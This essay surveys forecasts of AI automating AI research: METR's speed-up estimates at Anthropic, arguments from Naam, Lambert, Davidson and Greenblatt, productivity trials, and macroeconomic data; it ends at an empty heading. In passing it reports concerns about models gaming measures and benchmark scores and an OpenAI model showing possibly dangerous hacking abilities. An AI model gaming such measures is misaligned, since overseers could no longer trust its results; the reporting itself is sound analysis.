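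OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would still work under human supervision, so it would be less demanding to build than a SAR, and the target date is later than when the AI Futures Project expects a SAR. OpenAI's target may also differ from its forecast, since a company may choose a date it is confident of meeting or an ambitious one to motivate its staff.

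Anthropic has been bolder, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction but says it should be more precise. The post tries to state the prediction clearly enough to test, and concludes that it probably won't come true.

### What would make the forecast fail

METR's estimate could be too high. METR would not be surprised by a true pace anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and it says much of the redacted evidence can plausibly be read in several ways. At 1.3x, AI would be contributing far less than the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues used to filter their simulation. The research taste extrapolation would also give a later date, because it extends the recent pace.

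Bottlenecks could also slow research. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and computing power may matter more as other obstacles disappear. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so agents can't account for the whole increase. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of agent use.

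A bottleneck that kept the pace at 2x would rule out the most explosive scenarios, but the research taste extrapolation would still give 2027 because it already assumes a constant pace. For a SAR to be as far off as the mid-2030s, the pace would probably have to fall, or AI would have to be much further from expert research taste than the team believes.

Finally, developers could choose to slow down. The AI Futures Project's forecasters explicitly assume that developers won't, though the forecasters themselves want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A narrow restriction might not delay a SAR by much. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by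 59 per cent. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop.

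## The view that AI speeds up research without running away

Someone can accept that progress at Anthropic has doubled and still doubt that it will double again. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes one outcome between steady growth and a runaway, in which growth is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite within a finite time. Ramez Naam and Nathan Lambert doubt that the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to sustain itself. Tom Davidson considers the question open. Ryan Greenblatt expects AI to take over AI research, but probably some years later than the AI Futures Project expects.

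### Ramez Naam: the loop is too weak

Naam is a technology writer and novelist who foresaw the solar and battery booms early. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (27 September 2026), he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, but no sudden explosion soon.

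He grants that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but argues that real research is harder because OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding scores had led him to expect. OpenAI's figures may even overstate the agents' success, since The Rundown AI notes that the success charts exclude uncertain outcomes.

Agents have done worse when they had to plan the research themselves. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents received the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents designed and ran their own studies, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed badly at the rest, and they kept going when an approach had plainly stopped working.

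The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks models can learn this work because so much of it is easy to check. One test he describes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) is how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which a computer can score automatically. Another is how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Models became very good at mathematics by practising on problems with checkable answers, and he expects the same in AI research. But the NeurIPS agents failed mainly at deciding what to test and when to give up, and a score at the end of a project gives only slow feedback on those decisions.

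Naam also argues that huge increases in AI activity produce small increases in useful work. In a later essay, he reports that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That is about 7 per cent more experiments for each doubling of tokens. The comparison is rough because chips also limit the number of experiments, and the count doesn't show whether agents helped researchers choose better ones.

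The claim that progress shows no sign of accelerating has held up worst. Less than six weeks later, METR published its estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. Noah Smith (2026), the economics blogger who published Naam's essays, cautions in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that METR relied on Anthropic's internal index and on unpublished data, so readers have to guess how much to believe. But he also reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who doubt that an explosion is likely, agree that progress has accelerated.

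Naam also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, since longer training and more thinking time bring diminishing gains. Garicano and Imas similarly find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. These rising costs are a reason to expect a slowdown if money or chips run short. They don't explain the recent acceleration, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

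Naam adds that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace of progress, and Anthropic reports that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining it. This is evidence against a runaway, but if progress would otherwise have slowed, AI is already contributing more than the visible speed-up.

Naam attributes the rising costs to a general tendency for ideas to become harder to find, and Garicano and Imas reach the same conclusion about AI research from an economic model. Patel replies, in an essay that Smith quotes, that AI is unusually good at finding easy results that people have missed, because it is persistent and can connect ideas from neighbouring fields. A stock of overlooked ideas could keep research moving fast for a while, but it would not refute Naam unless AI kept finding new ones after the stock ran out.

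Because of these diminishing returns, Naam estimates that the whole loop has only a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself. At that strength, a 10 per cent improvement in AI would lead to a further improvement of 1 or 2 per cent, and the gains from later rounds would keep shrinking. Full automation would not remove the diminishing returns. Naam calls the calibration tentative and says better data could change it. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

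In October, Naam (2026) considered whether large numbers of agents could make up for a weak feedback loop. He concludes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents solves many problems sooner but does much less to help them solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

OpenAI's AI provided a counterexample when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, in 88 hours. Smith notes in his introduction to Naam's essay that many people credit a large swarm of agents for the solution. Mathematics may suit swarms unusually well, since agents can explore many lines of proof without waiting days for chips to finish an experiment.

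Naam gives no date for a runaway. By his own argument, he should change his mind if larger swarms start solving much harder research problems, or if agents make repeated conceptual breakthroughs.

### Nathan Lambert: steady gains despite friction

Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls his position "a moderate's view". In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as companies where thousands of agents work at once and are fairly productive. He expects this to greatly speed up work in the short term on important problems whose results are easy to measure.

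Lambert warns against mistaking that acceleration for self-improvement. A company that runs ten times as many agents gets more done even if none of them makes the next model better at research. He also doubts that the companies can keep devoting the same share of their growing computing power to their own research, especially once they go public and investors examine their finances.

He instead expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement". In an earlier Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicted that models would become central to AI development but that friction would keep the loop from running away. He expected more agents and compute to bring more waste and repetition. He borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes.

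Lambert agrees with Naam that adding more parallel agents brings diminishing returns. He adds that the research AI can automate is too narrow to outweigh the exponentially rising cost of better models. Politics and scarce resources also limit what companies can build, and AI can do much less about those limits.

Patel disputes the point about narrowness. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. Both proved useful almost everywhere. A study Patel paid for compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and attributed more of the progress in pre-training (a model's main training run) to better data than to better designs. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic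 text, which takes no expertise outside machine learning.

If so, AI could automate more of the work on data than Lambert's argument allows. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, thinks the hard part is the earlier step of turning vague goals into measures that a model can pursue without gaming them. Patel's examples of good measures only partly address her objection, because a company also wants models to do well at work for which nobody has yet found a good measure.

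Lambert suspects that the anxious, competitive culture of AI companies in San Francisco amplifies their employees' fears. That may explain how alarm spreads, but it isn't evidence about the pace of research. He accepts that the companies may have made frightening discoveries that outsiders haven't seen. He would expect something less predictable than steady gains if there were foundational breakthroughs that required imagination.

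He offers no date, but says his view is close to that of the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo does not expect superintelligence within the next eight years, that is, before late 2034, and a long pause would delay it further. But he thinks events will move so fast that people who predicted an early arrival will seem to have been right.

Lambert had more trouble with a podcast discussion that Patel hosted. He agreed with much of what the researchers John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill said about the limits of current methods, but was surprised by how soon they expected major milestones. The table is based on a summary that Lambert had an AI model prepare, with times counted from the interview.

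| Milestone | O'Neill | Millidge | Schulman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does ordinary white-collar work for a month at a time | About 1 year with direct access to software, 2 through a browser | About 3 years for full generality, 80–90% of it sooner | About 1 year for an "okay" version |
| AI makes AI researchers 10x as productive | 5–10 years | Finds 2 years plausible | About 2 years |
| AI surpasses top experts at all computer-based work | 5–10 years | About 5 years in the areas companies focus on | 3–4 years |

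Even the shortest forecast for a tenfold gain in productivity was two years. Cotra, writing after METR's report, estimated that researchers at Anthropic had already roughly reached that gain. The interview took place before that report, and the speakers may have meant something different by productivity, but the gap is large. Lambert expects the cycle of designing and testing experiments to become ten times as fast in the near future. He doesn't expect the same speed-up in forming hypotheses, building intuition or reaching a shared understanding with colleagues, and he thinks these will hold research back.

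### Tom Davidson: automation soon, an explosion uncertain

Davidson changed his mind in November more than he should have if Naam's or Lambert's arguments are right. METR's report convinced him that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and was improving faster than he had thought. Both are reasons to expect full automation sooner, though he gives no year for it.

He is much less sure what happens afterwards. The feedback might be strong enough to keep progress accelerating with a fixed stock of chips, or a shortage of compute for experiments might start to slow it. He thinks the doubled pace rules out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, because progress at Anthropic sped up when labour grew faster, even though compute did not. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, which he always considered more plausible.

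Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way". He says he is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project is, even though the Project used his simple model to get one of its 2027 dates.

The Project's side can point out that METR found no foreseeable bottleneck, which Davidson also counts as evidence for continued acceleration. But METR examined one company at a time when people still did part of the research. A better test of Davidson's view would be whether progress keeps speeding up as AI labour grows much faster than the supply of chips. If the pace levelled off, he would have reason to move towards Naam's view.

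Even without compounding, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he thinks society couldn't handle that. If he is comparing with the pace before AI helped, progress at Anthropic may already be close to twice as fast.

### Ryan Greenblatt: a later start

Greenblatt disagrees with the AI Futures Project mostly about when AI will be able to do the research. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), he raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30. By full automation he means that firing every human researcher would slow the work by only about 5 per cent. He made the estimate in February and March 2026, about eight months before METR's report.

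Several new models had beaten Greenblatt's expectations, and agents had finished enormous programming jobs when the results were easy to check. An agent can write a set of tests for such a job and keep revising its program until they pass, so a bad decision seldom ruins the result. Greenblatt had expected the time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It now seemed to be about twenty times as long, and possibly more than a hundred times.

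He tried this himself on two software projects that would each take people between 3 and 30 years. After an hour or two of instructions, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, they made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

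Greenblatt therefore doubts that excellent coding is enough. In March he thought that, if AI's research taste kept improving at the same rate, it would take at least several years to match that of the best researchers. He also expected the growth of computing power to start slowing within about three years. Either could delay automation well beyond 2028.

His median date for "AI R&D parity" is early 2031. Parity is the point at which a leading company would rather fire all its human researchers than go back to 2020's AI. Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was early 2030 at the time. His figures imply a median of 2034 for AI that beats top human experts at almost all cognitive work.

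If parity comes before 2035, Greenblatt expects the step from there to top-expert AI to take only about 1.75 years. His median dates for the two are three and a half years apart because each stage has some chance of taking very long, and those long delays add up. He can therefore expect a rapid advance once it begins and still give fairly late dates.

Those who expect a faster speed-up now have evidence that he lacked in March. The AI Futures Project's filtered simulation suggests that AI already has the research taste of a median researcher, and a direct demonstration that this taste is improving rapidly would undermine his main reason for expecting a delay. He also concedes that AI may not need excellent taste, because much of today's progress comes from fairly uninspired research. AIs that do engineering very quickly and have moderate taste could speed it up a lot while people supplied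 the ideas.

### Economic effects without an explosion

About six years separate GPT-3 from GPT-6. At Davidson's pace of two to three times the usual, an advance of that size would take two or three years. Patel expects AI research to achieve it in one. Even at Davidson's slower pace, the advance would arrive within a company's ordinary planning period for hiring and products.

Some of the economic effects don't depend on the feedback loop. In one of Greenblatt's projects, agents using models from early 2026 built a program that matched or beat a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. If businesses can cheaply copy software they now pay for, its makers will have to lower their prices or offer something harder to copy.

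On O'Neill's forecasts in the podcast, AI could become economically useful years before it becomes superintelligent. He expects AI to do a month of ordinary office work within a year or two, but not to surpass the best experts at all computer-based work for five to ten years. Businesses may need years to reorganise around the earlier system, but they could still start using it for a large share of office work before 2030, even if Naam and Lambert are right that AI research will not have run away by then.

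## The view that the economy will take years to feel it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if it learns to improve itself in the laboratory. They first argued this in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they compared their view with *AI 2027* and argued that a middle ground between the two is hard to find.

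### From a better model to a reorganised business

Narayanan restated the case in a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, which he published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He divides the path from research to economic change into four stages: researchers improve the models, companies build products on them, early users learn how to get good results, and organisations restructure themselves around the technology.

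In software, the first three stages have gone quickly. Models became good at writing code, companies turned them into coding agents, and engineers replaced casual prompting with more careful methods. Narayanan expects the restructuring to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software. He speculates that companies might one day stop buying mass-market programs and have their own staff produce one for each team.

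His main precedent is the electric factory. Owners first replaced the steam engine and left everything else as it was, which did not work well. They took about 40 years to learn that electric power can go wherever a machine needs it, so the whole floor can be arranged around the assembly line. Factories also had to train and hire workers differently. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) gave similar dates, with the switch beginning in the 1890s, electricity overtaking steam only around 1920, and the transition ending in the 1940s.

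A better model removes only some of the obstacles to adoption. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A business can safely hand over tasks to an agent that succeeds at the same 70 per cent of them every time, but if the failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check everything. Businesses also have to connect AI to their existing systems and give it knowledge that their staff have never written down. Regulators may have to change the rules, and new medicines need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

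Narayanan concludes that no single lab achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. By the same reasoning, he thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they stopped improving. He adds that his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously, but expects self-improvement in the near term to help mainly with things a computer can check, such as a model's speed and efficiency.

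The comparison with electricity is weakest where AI can do the reorganising. An agent can rewrite a company's software and draft its new procedures, while an electric motor could not redesign a factory. New companies can also build their work around AI from the start. Neither would shorten a clinical trial much or make a hospital accept an unreliable system. Adaptation could therefore take a few years in some industries and decades in others.

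### Output and its slowest parts

Even with instant adoption, the work that AI doesn't speed up would still limit productivity gains. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of software engineers' work before coding agents arrived. The rest was deciding what to build, and then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If coding took no time at all, an engineer could finish at most 1.5 times as much. The gain would be smaller if the other work grew, which Narayanan thinks may already be happening.

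Charles Jones and other economists apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and everything it makes takes equal amounts of two kinds of work, with 50 people doing each. AI then becomes able to do as much of the first kind as needed, but doesn't help with the second. If the 50 people who did the first kind can all move to the second, output doubles. It cannot grow further, because everything still needs the second kind of work and everyone is already doing it. If none of them can move, output doesn't rise.

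If AI makes a share *s* of all work free, the remaining work limits growth in output to a factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

| Share of work that becomes free | Largest possible rise in output | Yearly growth if the rise takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33x | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2x | 3.5% |
| 75% | 4x | 7.2% |
| 90% | 10x | 12.2% |
| 99% | 100x | 25.9% |

These figures show why AI could do a great deal of work before growth changed dramatically. Automating half of all work doubles output, while going from 90 to 99 per cent automation multiplies it by ten. Forecasters who expect AI to stall at half of all work could therefore agree about the next few years with those who expect it to do nearly all work, but disagree widely about later years.

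The argument limits growth less than it may seem to. An extra 3.5 per cent a year for 20 years would be an enormous change for a rich country. The example also assumes that cheap work can never replace expensive work. But a patient might accept a good automated consultation instead of waiting for a doctor, and output could then rise by more than the table shows. Better AI may also learn to do the remaining work, or to control robots that can.

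Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of self-improving AI to a 2017 paper in which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived the conditions under which automation by AI could cause accelerating or even explosive growth. Economists can therefore use the same theory to predict either a modest rise in growth or an explosion, depending on how much essential work they think AI will leave to people.

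### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also get better at AI research without improving equally at other work. Only the capabilities useful for improving algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow, feed back into the research. The broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy can lag behind.

Cunningham and colleagues express this as a condition. Let *E* be the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If *E* is above 1, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating. Broad capabilities accelerate only if *E* + *s* is above 1, where *s* is the percentage change in how strongly broad capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency for each further 1 per cent rise in that efficiency. *s* is positive if better algorithms are becoming more useful for broad capabilities and negative if they are becoming less useful.

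Suppose *E* is 1.2 and *s* is −0.3. Algorithms then improve faster and faster, but *E* + *s* is only 0.9, so the growth of broad capabilities slows. Cunningham and colleagues suggest why *s* might be negative. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and larger models might be enough to surpass people at improving algorithms, whereas other practical work may need data that AI companies don't have.

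A narrow acceleration could still be valuable. Cunningham and colleagues mention advances in computational chemistry that lead to new materials. But companies would have to manufacture those materials and find uses for them.

The split might not last. An AI system optimizing only for a benchmark score could find a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use it. Either would help with the work for which data is scarce. Impressive results in mathematics are weak evidence that this is happening, because both a narrow acceleration and the start of a broad one would produce them.

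### What businesses report

The most striking evidence of slow effects comes from a survey of executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that nearly 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers in four countries answered the survey between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but Cunningham and colleagues note that nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

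The executives expected a little more from the next three years. On average, they thought AI would raise their firm's productivity by 1.4 per cent, or less than half a per cent a year, and its output by 0.8 per cent. Because productivity would rise by more than output, the forecasts also imply that firms would use about 0.6 per cent less labour.

These answers are good evidence that the models of 2023 to 2025 changed little in most firms, but much weaker evidence about 2026. The survey closed in January, and for most of the three years it covered, agents could not finish tasks that take a person several hours. The executives' forecasts may also be too low, as AI experts' forecasts have been, because both groups judged from the models they knew.

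Estimates of how many firms use AI vary with who runs the survey and how. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), a note from the US Federal Reserve, uses Census Bureau data to put adoption at about 18 per cent of American firms at the end of 2025. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so a survey that includes more of them will find higher adoption. The adoption rate also doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI. A company where one manager occasionally drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI agents.

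In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report that executives at typical American firms described widespread but shallow use of AI. The executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services. Measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived. Most of the benefit seemed to come from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs.

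Experiments with individual workers have found clearer gains. In a July 2026 Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen suggest why these gains don't add up to much in the national figures. Experiments usually measure one task, such as writing code, and a firm may lose the time saved on that task at a later step. The results also come largely from office and information work, and may not apply to a sector like construction.

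### What the national statistics show

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 per cent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the increase to consumer spending and to business investment in software and the AI buildout.

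Companies are making that investment because they expect AI to pay off, but it would raise GDP for a while even if AI never made anyone more productive, because building a data centre adds to output. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports from the first estimate that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 per cent, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 per cent. Home building shrank as data centres crowded it out.

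Much of the equipment bought for AI is imported, and imports don't count towards American output, so Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) describes the net contribution of AI investment as more modest than the spending suggests. Quarterly growth also varies widely, from 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.2 per cent in the fourth, so one strong quarter is little evidence of a new trend.

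The effects of using AI are more likely to show up in productivity, or output per hour of work. The newest figures, for American businesses outside farming, are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December.

| Period | Productivity growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
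| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since early 1947 | 2.2% |

The latest quarter was the strongest since 2020, but the past year was only slightly better than the average since 1947. The improvement on the 2010s is real, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that most of it began before generative AI spread and that AI's effect has been small so far. The staff completed most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

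One figure in the December release fits the sceptical view less well. At corporations outside finance, productivity rose by 5 per cent over the year, more than twice the rate for business as a whole. The Bureau does not say why, and AI is only one possible reason. If AI were the cause, productivity should be pulling ahead in the industries that use it most. In earlier data, Soto and colleagues found faster growth in sectors such as information and finance, but those sectors' lead had been fairly steady over time, which suggests that AI was not the main reason for it.

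Official statistics could also miss some of the benefit. Statisticians often infer the output of a service from its revenue, so a firm that uses AI to do the same work for half the price can appear to produce less. People also get value from chatbots beyond what they pay. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who asked people how much they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that the benefit to users is substantially larger than AI companies' revenue. Growth could therefore be somewhat higher than the statistics show, although growth of 10 per cent a year would be hard to miss.

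A delay between investment and measured productivity is normal for technologies with many uses. The weak figures so far are what one would expect whether AI never matters much or large gains are several years away.

### How fast growth might become

Economists disagree about the size of the eventual gains. According to the Richmond Fed, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that very large gains for the whole economy were hard to derive from the kinds of tasks AI models were then meant to perform. His conclusion becomes less secure as the list of tasks grows. Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, but consider their size and timing very uncertain.

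Anthropic has published three growth scenarios, which are not forecasts. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), output grows by 2.4 per cent a year in the modest scenario, 5.4 per cent in the substantial one and 15.4 per cent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is 12 per cent overall and 18 per cent among people who do cognitive work. For comparison, broadband internet added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s.

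At those rates, output would double in about 29, 13 and 5 years. In the example with two kinds of work, making half of all work free can double output only once. If nothing else contributed, the extreme scenario would use up that gain in about five years, and AI would then have to take over much of the remaining work to keep growth at the same rate. The substantial scenario requires much less of AI but would still be a dramatic change from the growth of recent decades.

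The Bennett School's article also questions whether the scenarios overlook demand. Studies of AI and growth almost all examine how much more people could produce, and few examine what they would want to do with the extra output. If AI makes reports ten times cheaper to write, the economy gains little from producing ten times as many when nobody reads the extra ones.

The history of software is more encouraging. Narayanan notes in AI as Normal Technology that successive programming tools each made engineers nearly ten times as productive. Employment in software still grew by a factor of roughly 10,000, because people kept finding new uses for code. It isn't clear how many other kinds of work have that much unmet demand.

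### Revenue that already pays for chips

AI companies can benefit before national output rises. Todd calculated in spring 2026 that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

Anthropic accounted for most of the acceleration. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled. Todd doubted that this could last, partly because there weren't enough chips to serve so many customers. The combined growth rate could also fall once Anthropic had no more market share to win.

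If revenue grew eightfold in a year from the AI Futures Project's estimate for December 2025, it would reach $160 billion, which is still only about 0.15 per cent of world output. But that money also pays for a lot of computing power, so the loop in which sales pay for chips and chips help produce better models can speed up AI research long before it noticeably affects GDP.

The effects have also reached other companies and their customers. The price of renting AI chips had been falling by around 30 per cent a year, but Todd found that it rose by 30 per cent in the four months before he wrote. Carollo and colleagues report that data-centre demand has raised the prices of memory chips and other goods enough to increase headline inflation. The AI boom can therefore affect the prices households pay well before it affects their incomes.

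Two of the three senses of economic significance may therefore already apply, because AI companies are growing much faster and investors are changing their plans. Economy-wide growth has not clearly changed. The revenue figures don't prove that faster AI research caused the companies' faster growth, since sales would also have risen if models had improved at their old pace and more businesses had learned to use them.

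The loop is also less self-supporting than it looks from the revenue figures. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies fund most of their spending with money from investors, who are betting on future sales. Research can therefore run far ahead of adoption while investors remain patient. If businesses take decades to reorganise, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, sales may eventually fall short of what investors were promised. AI companies would then have less to spend on chips, which would start to slow their research too.

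## How much AI speeds up researchers, and what that does to progress

Estimates of how much AI helps researchers vary widely. In early 2025, a randomised trial found that AI made experienced programmers slower. By autumn 2026, Anthropic employees informally estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. Models improved a great deal in between, but the estimates also used different methods, and the most rigorous studies cover the oldest models.

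### Trials with programmers

Between February and June 2025, METR studied experienced open-source software developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls that the developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had actually slowed them down. Because METR assigned the tasks at random, the slowdown can't be explained by developers saving their hardest tasks for AI. But the trial is now out of date, since it tested tools that nobody at an AI company would still choose.

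METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. The new developers took 4 per cent less time. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

METR believes the true gains were larger, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent held back some tasks for fear of having to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, which would have shown a tenfold speed-up. Another completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how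 long any one task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of the missing gains in the data METR did collect. On tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, the speed-up was 12 per cent, compared with 6 per cent overall. This supports METR's explanation, but the difference is small. The average gain could be very large only if the tasks developers held back were quite unlike the ones they submitted.

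METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models bring "material acceleration", but the fuller update calls the data very weak evidence for how much the speed-up has grown. Repeating the trial won't easily settle how much. METR could assign people instead of tasks to the AI and no-AI groups, but the people who rely on AI most would then be even less likely to join.

### Staff estimates and code counts

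It is much easier to ask people how much AI helps them. Kwa reports that a METR survey of a wide range of engineers and researchers found an average self-reported uplift of around 2x. In Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey, the median answer was 4x. Cotra gives an informal figure of about 12x in autumn.

To answer such a question, people have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce an estimate of 4x to 2.7x and one of 12x to 8x, but nobody knows whether the error is still that large. People who last worked without AI a year ago may find the comparison even harder.

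AI also changes which tasks people do. Suppose an engineer spends an hour using an agent to build a chart that would have taken twenty hours by hand. She may report a twentyfold speed-up, but if the chart was worth only an hour of her time, she has gained nothing.

In May 2026, METR criticised a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way, because it had too few respondents, offered answer options that were too coarse and framed the questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but because of other evidence, including its own tests.

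Code counts don't depend on researchers' opinions of their own productivity. Kwa uses the eightfold increase in merged code at Anthropic to estimate the uplift to research labour. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest version of his model, the uplift is *M*^β, where *M* is the growth in code output and β is the share of time previously spent coding. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is about 2.8x.

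In the opening example, coding also became eight times as fast, but the researcher wrote only 1.8 times as much code because she needed one program per experiment. Even instant coding would only have doubled the amount she wrote. An eightfold increase therefore means either that engineers have found many other valuable uses for code or that much of the new code has little value.

Kwa also tried different assumptions about how easily coding can replace other research work. His estimate stayed between about 2.75x and 2.9x across the range he considers plausible. If coding is a poor replacement, coding must have become more than twenty times as fast to produce so much code, which leaves researchers a lot of time for other work. If it is a good replacement, researchers must have moved much of their time into coding, so coding itself has sped up less.

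The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also write longer programs to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.8, Anthropic's eightfold increase becomes 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to about 2x. Engineers may also write code because it's fun to do with AI. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, including a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other.

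Longer programs probably can't explain the whole increase. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, code per person was 2.5 times the earlier level. It then more than tripled in six months. AI also helps with work other than coding, and if it made that work just 1.3 times as fast, the 2.8x estimate would rise to 3.2x. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

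OpenAI has published some evidence based on how often researchers seek technical help, rather than on opinions or lines of code. Attendance fell in 2026 at office hours that several teams held to help researchers fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also declined. Agents seem to have removed a real obstacle for researchers, but these signs can't be turned into an uplift figure.

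### Direct tests of ability

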